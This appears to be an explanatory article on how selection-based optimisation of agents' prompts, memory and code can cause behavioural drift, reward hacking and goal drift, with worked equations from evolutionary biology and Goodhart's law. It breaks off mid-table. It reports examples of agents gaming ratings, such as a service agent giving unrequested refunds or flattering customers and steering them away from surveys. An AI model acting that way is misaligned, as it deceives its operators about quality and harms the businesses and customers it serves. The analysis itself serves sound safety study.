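# Goal drift in AI agents whose prompts, memory or code are optimised by selection

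## What is being optimised, and what does goal drift mean here?

An AI agent is a language model together with the prompts, memory, tools and program code that let it act over many steps, such as looking something up, editing a file and checking the result. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. The rest of the agent is ordinary text and software, which engineers now call the harness. Strands Agents' *Introducing Harness Optimizer*, the announcement of an open-source library, uses the word for the configuration and scaffolding around a model.

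Most teams that run agents don't change the model's weights. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use, and 14 of them used off-the-shelf models without further training. These teams avoided retraining because it takes a lot of work and has to be repeated when the underlying model changes. Teams that don't retrain the model improve their agents by changing the harness instead.

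People mostly do that by hand, but researchers have also built programs that do it automatically. These programs make altered copies of a prompt, a memory store or a piece of code, measure how well the agent performs with each, and keep the copies that score well. Scores can rise in ways the designer didn't anticipate, and the resulting agent may behave in ways nobody asked for. It may even act as though it had a different aim from the one its designers assigned. This is called goal drift, and it is much harder to establish than a change in behaviour.

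### One turn of the cycle

One example is an online shop's customer-service agent that runs on a frozen model. Its harness consists of a page of instructions, tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds, and a log of past conversations. The shop wants the agent to solve problems fairly and at reasonable cost, but it measures the agent's performance by the one-to-five-star ratings that customers can leave after each chat.

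The agent handles, say, 200 conversations under its current instructions, and the shop averages the ratings. A second language model reads the worst-rated transcripts and writes five revised versions of the instructions. The shop tries each version on a fraction of its customers and replaces the old instructions with the version that gets the highest average rating. The process then repeats with the next 200 conversations.

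Each version of the page is a variant. The average rating is the fitness score, a stand-in for what the shop wants. Mutation is the step in which the model rewrites the page. The chain of versions from the original page to the current one is a lineage, and after thirty turns the page may not contain a single sentence that anyone at the shop wrote. Selection pressure is how strongly the score determines which variants survive and get copied. It is high if only the best of the five goes forward and low if the shop chooses almost at random.

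The example is close to an existing product. *AgentCore optimization*, part of Amazon Web Services' documentation, describes a loop that takes recordings of real conversations and an evaluator whose scores it tries to improve. The loop generates new system prompts (an agent's standing instructions) and tool descriptions, and tests them in controlled experiments.

### The cycle in symbols

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, write the cycle down formally. They describe the agent at step $t$ as

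$$A_t = (\Theta_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)$$

where $\Theta_t$ is the model, chiefly its weights, $M_t$ is memory and other context, $T_t$ is the set of tools and skills, and $W_t$ is the workflow, including the routing of work between several agents. The service agent's page of instructions fits most naturally under $M_t$. With a frozen model $\Theta$ never changes, and all the movement happens in the other three.

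Three lines cover the running and scoring:

$$o_t = O(E_t, g_t), \qquad \tau_t \sim \pi_{A_t}(\cdot \mid g_t, o_t), \qquad f_t = F(\tau_t, g_t, E_t, E_{t+1})$$

Here $g_t$ is the goal of the current task, such as settling one customer's complaint. $E_t$ is the world outside the agent: the customer's messages, the order database and web pages. The function $O$ turns part of that world into an observation, $o_t$. The agent's behaviour, $\pi_{A_t}$, assigns a probability to each possible course of action, given the goal and the observation. The full record of what the agent did, $\tau_t$, is one draw from those probabilities, so the same agent can act differently on two identical complaints. $F$ turns that record, and the state of the world before and after, into feedback $f_t$, which in the shop is the star rating and any comment.

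Three more lines cover the change to the agent:

$$\Delta_t = P_\psi(A_t, \tau_t, f_t, E_{t+1}), \qquad \delta_t^\star \sim \pi^{\mathrm{evo}}_{\psi,t}(\cdot \mid \Delta_t, \hat{u}_t, c_t), \qquad A_{t+1} = U_\psi(A_t, \delta_t^\star)$$

$P$ proposes a set of candidate changes, $\Delta_t$. The evolution policy $\pi^{\mathrm{evo}}$ picks one, $\delta_t^\star$, which can be to change nothing. $U$ then commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the choice, which yields the next agent, $A_{t+1}$. $\psi$ denotes the settings of this update machinery.

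Two symbols in the middle line matter most for safety. The score estimate $\hat{u}_t$ measures how useful a candidate looks to the current evaluator. The authorisation condition $c_t$ stands for the evidence of safety and permission required before anyone commits the candidate. Chen and colleagues deliberately separate the two, under the motto "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion". A rise in stars is evidence that new instructions please customers, but not that the shop would allow them.

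In practice $c_t$ is usually a safety gate, a test that a variant must pass before the system can keep or deploy it. A gate covers only the requirements written into it. If the shop's gate checks only for rude language and leaked addresses, a variant that gives refunds too freely will pass. Many optimisers have no safety gate. The basic selection rules of the systems below contain a $\hat{u}$ but no $c$, apart from checks that the code still runs.

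The notation describes one agent over time. Many optimisers instead keep a population of variants, each with its own $A_t$, and must also choose which variants to copy from.

### How working systems fill in the steps

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to mutate prompts. It keeps a population of units, each containing task prompts (text that goes in front of a question) and a mutation prompt (an instruction for rewriting task prompts, such as "Make a variant of the prompt"). Fitness is accuracy on a random batch of 100 questions with known answers. The system draws two units, compares their scores, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. The mutation prompts also mutate, so the way the system varies prompts changes during the run.

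Selection can favour odd prompts whose wording doesn't explain why they score higher. On a set of grade-school maths problems, one of Promptbreeder's best prompts was the single word "SOLUTION", which scored 83.9%. A rival method had reached 80.2% with a sentence that told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves prompts by diagnosing their failures, whereas Promptbreeder mostly reworded them. GEPA runs a prompt on a small batch of tasks and collects the full record of reasoning, tool calls and error messages. A language model uses this record, the scores and any written feedback to diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. The new version enters the pool only if it scores higher than its parent on the same batch.

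To choose the next parent, GEPA scores every member of the pool on a separate set of tasks and notes which members do best on each task. It drops any member that another matches or beats on every task and beats on at least one. Then it picks a parent at random from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each member is best. A prompt with a middling average score can therefore become a parent if it handles a few awkward cases better than anything else in the pool. In the shop, a page of instructions that deals unusually well with lost parcels would stay in the pool alongside one that excels at returns.

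The text can grow a great deal along the way. For one document-search step, GEPA started from a single line that told the model to produce a query from two inputs. It ended with something like a page of lessons, warnings and worked examples. (Whether such prompts change behaviour that the score never measured is a separate matter.)

Memory systems often don't compare versions and keep the better one. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent a store of short notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some content. Before a task, the agent searches the store for notes that resemble the task, regardless of how useful they have been before, and adds them to its instructions. Afterwards, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing a correct answer, and writes new notes from it, including warnings drawn from failures. These notes are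 added to the existing ones. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, success on WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, rose from 40.5% to 48.8%.

For workflows, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, searched over programs that determine which calls to a model happen in what order and with which prompts. The model stays the same while prompts and wiring vary. In each round AFlow picks an earlier workflow and has a language model alter it in light of which past alterations helped or hurt. It runs the result several times on validation problems and records the outcome in a tree. The rule for picking is explicit enough to put numbers on selection pressure. Among $n$ candidates, workflow $i$ with score $s_i$ comes up with probability

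$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the best score so far, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.4. A fifth of the probability is blind to scores and falls equally on every candidate. The remainder favours high scorers, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply. With scores in percentage points, a workflow five points behind the leader gets about 14% of the leader's weight in the score-based part. With the same scores written as fractions of one, it would get 98%, and selection would all but vanish. So the pressure depends on details that few people would think of as safety-relevant, such as the units of the score.

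In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent edit its own program. A Gödel machine is a theoretical device that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help; the Darwin version instead tests the rewrite on a benchmark. The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one. It is more likely to pick a parent that scores well and has few working children. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes a feature and writes it into its code to produce a child. If the child compiles and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Over 80 rounds, performance on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

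These agents could not edit the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the modification procedure itself can be changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a Huxley-Gödel Machine that guides its search by the productivity of clades, each made up of an agent and its descendants.

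### How common such methods are

There are few firm figures on how many deployed agents have automatically optimised prompts. Pan and colleagues asked how deployed agents get their prompts in a survey that ran from July to October 2025. Of 53 systems, 9% used an automatic prompt optimiser, while 79% had prompts written by people, with or without a language model's help. Only one of the 20 teams they interviewed had explored automated optimisation. Four members of the research team also worked on GEPA, and many respondents probably came from the team's professional networks, so unfamiliarity with such tools probably doesn't explain the low number. Pan and colleagues caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence.

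The tools have since become easier to get. On 30 April 2026 AWS opened its version of the loop to customers (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview*, 2026). According to GEPA's project page, the method has more than 50 production uses, at companies including Shopify, Databricks, Dropbox and OpenAI, and can optimise code and whole agent designs as well as prompts. DSPy, a toolkit that includes GEPA, publishes its own list of companies. These self-reported counts show that some large firms use automated optimisation in production, but not what share of agents is optimised this way.

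### Three processes that share the word "evolution"

Evolution by selection requires variation, heredity and differential copying. Individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents in the respects in which the parents differ from others, and some variants must leave more copies than others because of those differences. It doesn't require genes or life. Promptbreeder meets all three conditions because rewriting makes prompts differ, a mutated copy usually keeps some of its parent's text, and the winner's mutated copy replaces the loser. One of its nine mutation operators deliberately removes heredity by writing a new prompt from the problem description alone. A search that used only that operator would still be trial and error, but nothing would pass from one generation to the next.

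Much of what researchers call self-evolving doesn't meet the three conditions. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) defines self-evolving reasoning as an agent's capacity to improve its own reasoning through experience, with feedback and memory as the core mechanisms. This definition doesn't require variants to compete. Chen and colleagues call any agent self-evolving if its own experience updates its reusable state, for example by refining strategies through reflection or adding to a library of skills.

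In reflection, an agent (or a model working on its behalf) reads the record of what happened and revises the only version. The service agent might rewrite its page after every bad review, with no rival page to compare. In accumulation, nobody rewrites anything, but the log of past chats gets longer and the agent's behaviour shifts because more of the log is in its context. Chen's notation can describe both, since reflection puts a single candidate into $\Delta_t$ and accumulation commits whatever arrives.

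Actual systems combine reflection, selection and accumulation. GEPA uses reflection to write variants and selection to choose which to keep. ReasoningBank uses reflection to distil notes, then accumulates them. A memory store that admitted only successful attempts would be filtering by score, which is a partial form of selection.

The distinction matters most when explaining a failure. Suppose the shop's instructions have become lax about refunds after thirty rounds. Lax variants may have earned more stars, or the rewriting model may make any text slightly more accommodating on each pass, regardless of the ratings. The second explanation would be mutation bias rather than selection. A neutral control separates the two by repeating the thirty rounds of copying and rewriting but choosing the survivors at random. Any laxness that also appears in the control was not caused by the ratings. Testing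 for accumulation requires a different comparison, such as the same log with the ratings shuffled among the conversations.

### Drift, lost skill and gamed scores

Behavioural drift is any lasting change in what an agent does across versions, whatever the cause. For example, by version 30 the service agent may have started opening every reply with an apology. This change may be harmless, and the shop may even like it.

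Sometimes an agent gets worse at its assigned job without its goal changing. Suppose a rewrite drops the line that explains how the order system writes dates. The agent now reads 3 April as 4 March and rejects valid returns. Customers would think the agent had become stingy, but it has lost skill and still has the same goal.

Reward hacking means obtaining a high score without doing what the designers meant the score to measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that matches the shop example. A service agent whose memory links refunds with positive feedback starts offering refunds to customers who haven't asked for them. Its ratings rise, but the shop loses money. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking because it arises in use, not in training.

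Goal drift is behavioural drift best explained by the agent pursuing a different goal from the one it was assigned. Unasked refunds don't establish goal drift, because the agent may only have picked up a habit of offering refunds to unhappy customers. If the shop took the refund tool away, an agent with only that habit could no longer act on it, but an agent that had come to pursue ratings would look for other ways to raise them, such as offering vouchers, flattering customers, or steering angry ones away from the survey. A new goal becomes the better explanation only when there is evidence like this, that the agent changes its methods while pursuing the same end.

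With a frozen model, the new goal can also be stated outright in the text. A rewrite might turn "resolve the customer's problem" into "make sure the customer leaves five stars", which anyone reading the text can see. The change can also be harder to spot, as the prompt "SOLUTION" suggests.

Shao and colleagues coined a broader term, misevolution, for self-improvement that "deviates in unintended ways, leading to undesirable or even harmful outcomes". It covers changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. Because the term is defined by outcome, it includes both gaming a score and using an insecure tool the agent has made, though neither has to involve a change of goal. Shao and colleagues also compared models before and after training on data the models had generated themselves, and found that every one had become less safe.

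Many safety results in this field are reported as a refusal rate or an attack success rate. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that an agent declines. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the harmful or attacker-chosen outcome occurs, though each benchmark defines it differently. The two need not add up to 100%, since an agent can accept a harmful request and then fail to carry it out. Neither rate measures the agent's goals. The refusal rate could fall because the agent has acquired a new goal, or because its accumulated notes have grown so long that it no longer heeds an earlier warning.

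It could also be a side effect. Instructions that make the service agent warmer may also make it more lenient. If customers give warmer agents more stars, leniency will spread along with warmth, even though no customer rewarded leniency itself. Biologists call such a trait a correlated trait, because it changes when selection acts on another trait that varies with it.

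## Why does selecting for one measured trait change others?

The shop agent's warmth and leniency are correlated traits. Biologists have studied such traits for decades, and two of their equations apply to prompts with little change. The Price equation divides any change in a trait's population average into a part due to selection and a part due to copying. An equation by Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold predicts how far a trait will move when selection acts on a correlated one. Both equations apply even when the score is not faulty, and a faulty score causes further problems.

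### The Price equation

Take a pool of prompts and some trait $z$, such as the share of answers that the agent checks before replying. Let $w$ be the number of copies a prompt leaves in the next round. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes the change in the average of $z$ from one round to the next as

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

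A bar or an E marks an average over the pool. The selection term is the covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$, which is the average of the products $wz$ minus the product of the averages of $w$ and $z$. It is positive if prompts with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. In the copying term, $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between a prompt and its own copies.

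The derivation takes one step. Let $q_i$ be prompt $i$'s share of the pool, and let $q_i' = q_i w_i/\bar w$ be the share of the next pool that descends from it. If those descendants have an average trait value of $z_i'$, then

$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i q_i' z_i' - \sum_i q_i z_i = \sum_i (q_i' - q_i)\,z_i + \sum_i q_i'(z_i' - z_i)$$

The sum with $q_i' - q_i$ is the selection term and the sum with $z_i' - z_i$ is the copying term.

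Suppose four prompts make the agent check its answers 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of the time, and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies. The average rate of checking is 0.50 and the average number of copies is 1. The covariance is

$$\frac{0(0.8) + 1(0.6) + 1(0.4) + 2(0.2)}{4} - 1(0.50) = 0.35 - 0.50 = -0.15$$

If the copies are exact, the copying term is zero and the average checking rate falls from 0.50 to 0.35. If the rewriting model adds 0.05 to every copy's checking rate, the copying term is $+0.05$ and the average falls only to 0.40.

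This can happen even if the score doesn't measure checking. The score might count finished tasks per minute, for example, and checking takes time. A team that studied only the rewriting model would also predict the wrong direction of change, since every rewrite makes the agent more careful while the pool becomes less careful. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, notes that selection and transmission often push a trait in opposite directions and can reach a balance. If each rewrite added 0.15 in this example, the average would stay at 0.50 even though selection was removing the most careful prompts. An unchanged average therefore doesn't show that selection has no effect on a trait.

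In the equation, choosing survivors at random makes the covariance zero on average, so a neutral control measures the copying term. In a pool of four, chance can produce a large covariance in any single run, so a control needs several runs. Even the average over those runs can differ from the copying term under selection, because the term weights each parent by the number of copies it leaves, and selection changes which parents leave copies. If the rewriting model tends to lengthen short prompts and shorten long ones, neutral runs will give a wrong estimate of its effect in a pool that selection has filled with short prompts.

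Frank reports that Martin Nowak, Matthijs van Veelen and others call the equation a mathematical tautology because it holds for any data and so predicts nothing. He agrees that it is an identity, and had used the word "tautology" himself, but he values it for separating selection from everything else. This seems right for prompts. A team with a complete log of parents, copies and trait values can work out afterwards how much of a change came from selection. The effect of a safety gate counts as selection too, because a variant that fails the gate leaves no copies. But the team can't use the equation to forecast the next round without further assumptions about $w$ and $\Delta z$.

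### Predicting the side effect

Plant and animal breeders make such forecasts with the breeder's equation, $\Delta z = h^2 S$. $S$ is the average trait value of the chosen parents minus that of the whole population. Heritability, $h^2$, is the fraction of the variation in a trait that parents pass on predictably. *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character* (Rogers, 2023) shows that $S$ is Price's covariance with $w$ first divided by its average.

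Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, extended this to many traits at once:

$$\mathbf R = \mathbf G \boldsymbol\beta$$

$\mathbf R$ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. $\boldsymbol\beta$, the selection gradient, lists how much relative fitness rises with each trait while the others stay fixed. $\mathbf G$ is a matrix of heritable variances and covariances, which record how far traits vary in ways that offspring inherit, and how far they vary together. For two traits this becomes

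$$R_1 = G_{11}\beta_1 + G_{12}\beta_2, \qquad R_2 = G_{22}\beta_2 + G_{12}\beta_1$$

The product $G_{12}\beta_1$ is the side effect. It moves trait 2 even when $\beta_2$ is zero.

Suppose the shop rates every version of its instructions from 0 to 1 for warmth (trait 1) and leniency (trait 2). Each trait has a heritable variance of 0.04, and their covariance is 0.03. Let $\beta_1 = 1$, so an extra 0.1 of warmth brings 10% more copies, and let $\beta_2 = 0$, so customers are indifferent to leniency. Warmth then rises by 0.04 per round and leniency by 0.03.

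The shop notices and starts to penalise leniency in the score, with $\beta_2 = -0.5$. Leniency still rises, by $0.04(-0.5) + 0.03(1) = 0.01$. To hold it level, the shop needs $\beta_2 = -0.75$, and warmth then improves by only 0.0175 per round, less than half its earlier rate. An unwanted trait can therefore keep rising under a mild penalty, and a penalty large enough to stop it may slow the improvement the team wanted.

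Darwin's finches show the same pattern. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* describes 634 medium ground finches measured in 1976, of which 15% survived to 1977. Selection favoured heavier birds ($\beta = 0.477$) and deeper bills ($0.528$), and weakly favoured shorter bills ($-0.144$). Yet average bill length in the next generation was about 3% greater than before. Bill length had genetic correlations of 0.95 with weight and 0.9 with bill depth, so selection for heavier birds and deeper bills lengthened bills more than direct selection shortened them.

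The same chapter describes an experiment in which Wilkinson bred stalk-eyed flies for ten generations, using only males with unusually long or short eye-stalks and picking the females at random. The females' eye-stalks changed too. Two unselected lines served as controls, much as a neutral control does for prompts.

Prompts can have correlated traits too. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between an agent's accuracy and how much text it produced in a simulated arithmetic market.

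Using $\mathbf G\boldsymbol\beta$ to predict how prompts will change assumes that fitness varies roughly linearly with each trait. Rogers explains that when the relationship is curved, $\beta$ is the average slope over the current population. If customers like warmth up to a point and then find it cloying, a slope measured in the first round will be misleading by the tenth.

It also counts only inherited variation. Suppose one set of instructions runs on a quiet Sunday, when customers are relaxed and ask for few refunds. It will get high ratings and look strict about refunds, but its copies won't inherit either effect because the quiet day caused both. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) discuss an alternative that avoids mistaking such effects for inherited ones by estimating the genetic covariance between each trait and fitness directly. However, this method can't distinguish a trait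 that selection favours from one that changes only because it is correlated with a favoured trait, and the shop usually wants to know which is which.

The least secure assumption behind the prediction $\mathbf G\boldsymbol\beta$ is that the covariances in $\mathbf G$ stay constant. Walsh (2016) writes in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* that starting variances usually suffice to predict a few generations of response but lose their predictive power in the long run. They may lose it sooner for prompts than for finches, because a rewriting model can break the link between warmth and leniency in a single step by writing "be warm, but never refund outside the policy". This also makes an unwanted correlation easier to fix in a prompt than in an animal's anatomy. $\mathbf G\boldsymbol\beta$ also has no term for a rewriting model that steadily pushes traits in one direction, so a forecast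 has to add that push separately.

### Four ways for a score to come apart from its goal

Lande and Arnold's equation relates traits to one another, whereas Goodhart's law concerns the relation between the score and what the designer wants. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law.

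Regressional Goodhart occurs because a measure correlates imperfectly with the true goal. The simplest model is $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $M$ is the measure and $G$ is now the true goal (not Lande and Arnold's matrix). Selecting the highest $M$ selects partly for high $G$ and partly for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the best player.

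In extremal Goodhart, selection moves the system to a region where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. The designer may have fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change past some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. In the shop, one apology may please an annoyed customer, so an evaluator tuned on ordinary chats may learn to reward apologies. After thirty rounds of selection, the agent apologises in every sentence, unlike in any chat in the tuning data. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

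Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the measure, or on something that feeds into it, without improving the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which concerns learned scorers, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but lengthening an answer without adding information doesn't make it better. Similarly, if the rewriting model in the shop example adds "ask the customer for five stars", it can raise ratings without improving the service.

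Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with aims of its own. Customers may learn that threatening to leave a one-star review gets them a refund, and selection on ratings will then favour an agent that gives in to threats. The agent or the rewriting model could in principle be the adversary too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its models were probably not capable of adversarial strategies, but warns that later ones might be and that its findings might then fail. Even without an adversary, blind selection of prompts can favour a variant that exploits the star rating when nothing in the system represents the rating as a target.

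The shop agent's leniency is both a correlated trait of the prompts and an error in the score. A scoring error causes drift when it depends on something that copies inherit.

### The best of many noisy scores

A simple calculation shows how large the effect of regressional Goodhart can be. The shop tries five versions on 40 chats each. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, so the average of 40 has a standard error of about $1.2/\sqrt{40} = 0.19$ stars. Suppose all five versions are equally good. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the five averages will be, on average, 1.16 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will look about 0.22 stars better than it is. With fifty versions and the same 40 chats each, the overestimate grows to about 0.43 stars.

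Now let the versions really differ, with true averages that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The best estimate of a version's real advantage is its apparent advantage multiplied by

$$\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2} = \frac{0.010}{0.010 + 0.036} \approx 0.22$$

where $\sigma_G$ is the spread of true quality and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the chance error. This fraction does the job that heritability does in the breeder's equation. The winner of five will look about 0.25 stars better than average and will really be about 0.05 better. If the shop quadruples the chats to 160 per version, the real gain rises to about 0.08 and the exaggeration shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08.

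Noise of this kind inflates reports of progress, and testing the winner on a fresh batch of chats will reveal it. Noise alone doesn't push behaviour in any direction, because luck isn't linked to any trait. But if the evaluator overrates long replies, the error recurs in every batch, and replies will get longer each round. Collecting more chats makes this slightly worse, because with less noise, selection favours long replies more efficiently.

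The effect of selection depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on their size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the model $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them. It finds only a very weak form of the law when the discrepancies are normally distributed. In the shop's case, a higher score would then always predict at least slightly higher quality. But if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of the goal. The highest scores then come mostly from the largest errors, and among those scores, a higher score goes with lower quality. A coding benchmark would have such errors if a bug awarded full marks for an empty file.

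### Weights, outputs and prompts compared

These problems may depend on what is being optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares reward hacking under three kinds of optimisation: retraining a model's weights, choosing among several outputs, and revising a prompt that the system keeps for later use. Choosing among outputs is selection in a narrower sense than before, because the system returns the highest-scoring of several answers to a question and changes nothing for the next question.

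Wahi illustrates the comparison with an artificial system that has only five possible outputs, so that anyone can calculate every result exactly.

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Score A | Score B | Prompt feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | −1 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
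| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2 |

Output c is the best. Score A is too high for outputs d and e, which are poor and rare. Score B is close to the true value for every output except a, which is both the worst and the most common. Before any optimisation, the average true value is 0.3085.

Each route has its own formula for the new probability of output $i$, where $p_0(i)$ is its starting probability and $\hat R(i)$ its score:

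$$\text{weights: } q(i) \propto p_0(i)\,e^{\lambda \hat R(i)} \qquad \text{outputs: } q(i) = F_i^{\,n} - F_{i-1}^{\,n} \qquad \text{prompts: } q(i) \propto p_0(i)\,e^{t f_i}$$

For weights, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the optimiser favours high scores, and runs from 0 to 20. For outputs, $n$ is the number of draws, and $F_i$ is the starting probability of drawing output $i$ or anything that scores lower. For prompts, $f_i$ is the feature in the last column, and $t$ ranges from −2 to 2. The prompt can only tilt the whole distribution towards one end of that feature, and the optimiser picks the tilt that scores best.

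These are the resulting true values. Wahi reports the results for score A and for prompts under score B. The number of draws at the peak and the other values for score B follow from the same inputs.

| Route | True value under score A | True value under score B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | rises to 0.666, then falls to 0.398 at $\lambda = 20$ | falls to 0.095 at $\lambda = 20$ |
| Outputs | rises to 0.680 at 8 draws, then falls towards 0.100 | 0.179 at 2 draws, 0.003 at 8 |
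| Prompts | 0.603 at the limit, $t = 2$ | 0.042 at the limit, $t = -2$ |

Under score A, moderate optimisation more than doubles the true value. At first it mainly replaces a and b with c. Once c is common, further gains in score come from replacing c with d and e, which lowers the true value. With 100 draws the average score is 0.95, but the true value is 0.29, slightly lower than with no optimisation. The prompt avoids the largest fall in true value because its limited tilt can't put all the probability on e.

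Score B lacks that protection. The flaw affects an output that is already common, and a modest tilt towards a is enough to exploit it. Taking eight draws, which is the best choice under score A, leaves almost none of the true value under score B.

Price's covariance gives the direction of the first step in both cases. In the starting distribution, the covariance between score and true value is about $+0.10$ for A and $-0.03$ for B. Under A, the covariance shrinks to almost zero by eight draws and then turns negative. A team that checked the correlation between its score and its goal only at the start would have approved score A with no warning of the later decline.

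Retraining, choosing among outputs and revising a prompt differ in which behaviours they can produce and how lasting their effects are. Retraining can change the probabilities of many behaviours at once, and can make common a behaviour that was once too rare to appear in any practical number of samples, but the resulting weights are hard for people to interpret. Choosing among outputs can return only what the model already produces, so a rare exploit appears only if enough outputs are sampled, and it needn't affect the answer to the next question. A revised prompt, including any mistake in it, applies to every later input. People can read it, compare it with earlier versions and undo it, though Wahi stresses that a readable change can still have effects that are hard to foresee.

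A small shift from the starting behaviour can be more dangerous than a large one. In an example from Wahi, three outputs are equally likely and all truly worthless, but a faulty score rewards the second. One system shifts the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and another to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The first shift is about twenty times as large by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (0.280 against 0.013). But it makes the wrongly rewarded output less likely. The smaller shift makes that output more likely, so only the smaller shift makes the score more misleading than it was at the start.

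If the score's errors all lie within a range of width $m$, moving behaviour by a divergence of $d$ can change the average overstatement by at most $m\sqrt{d/2}$. For the best of $n$ draws, $d$ is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Capping a prompt's length does not limit the overstatement in this way, because a one-line instruction can change behaviour more than a page of additions.

Wahi ran no language models for the comparison, and doesn't claim that real prompts act like the tilt in the formula. The example shows that no ranking of the three routes holds for every flaw in a score, but it can't show how often harmful flaws occur in practice. Wahi cites one case from production, in which a revised prompt raised a judging model's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt included vocabulary that the judging model favoured, but precision in finding defects, which was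 the actual job, didn't change.

### When selection should do little harm

The most obvious safeguard is a score accurate enough to put the versions in the right order. If an evaluator adds the same half-star to every version, the order doesn't change and selection keeps the same ones. The evaluator also has to rank the variants that the search will find correctly, and these may look quite unlike the ones on which the team tested it. Score A ranks a, b and c correctly, and those three make up 96% of the starting outputs.

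Weak selection pressure helps when the score works in the ordinary range and fails only at the extremes. A team that stops after eight draws under score A gets nearly all the benefit and little of the damage. No amount of pressure is safe under score B. Small changes also add up over a lineage. If the shop cut its selection gradient for warmth to a tenth of its value, leniency would rise by 0.003 per round instead of 0.03, but thirty rounds would still add 0.09 if the covariances held. Weak selection also does not reduce mutation bias, which then accounts for a larger share of the remaining change.

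Correlations between traits can also help the designer. If prompts that make an agent check its sources also make it more accurate, selecting for accuracy will spread source-checking even if no one measures it. LibreTexts describes this effect in populations on a fitness landscape, where correlations between traits speed adaptation when they align with the direction in which fitness increases, and slow or divert it when they run across that direction. A team can check whether correlations are helping by measuring the unscored traits it cares about in the current pool. It needs to repeat the measurement every few rounds because the correlations can change as the prompts do.

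## What happens when prompts are selected for their scores?

Pilgrim and colleagues built their simulated arithmetic market to test whether selecting agents for one trait would also change a trait the market didn't reward. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same frozen model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submit a number.

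Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer but nothing for length. In the token market, it paid one unit for every token it wrote (a token is a word or part of one), with no fine for errors. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace each one, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The rewriting instruction didn't mention accuracy, length or money. The agents weren't told the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't plan around the rule.

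The neutral control had no payments. Two random agents left each round, and mutated copies of other random agents took their places. These are averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Final agents from the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
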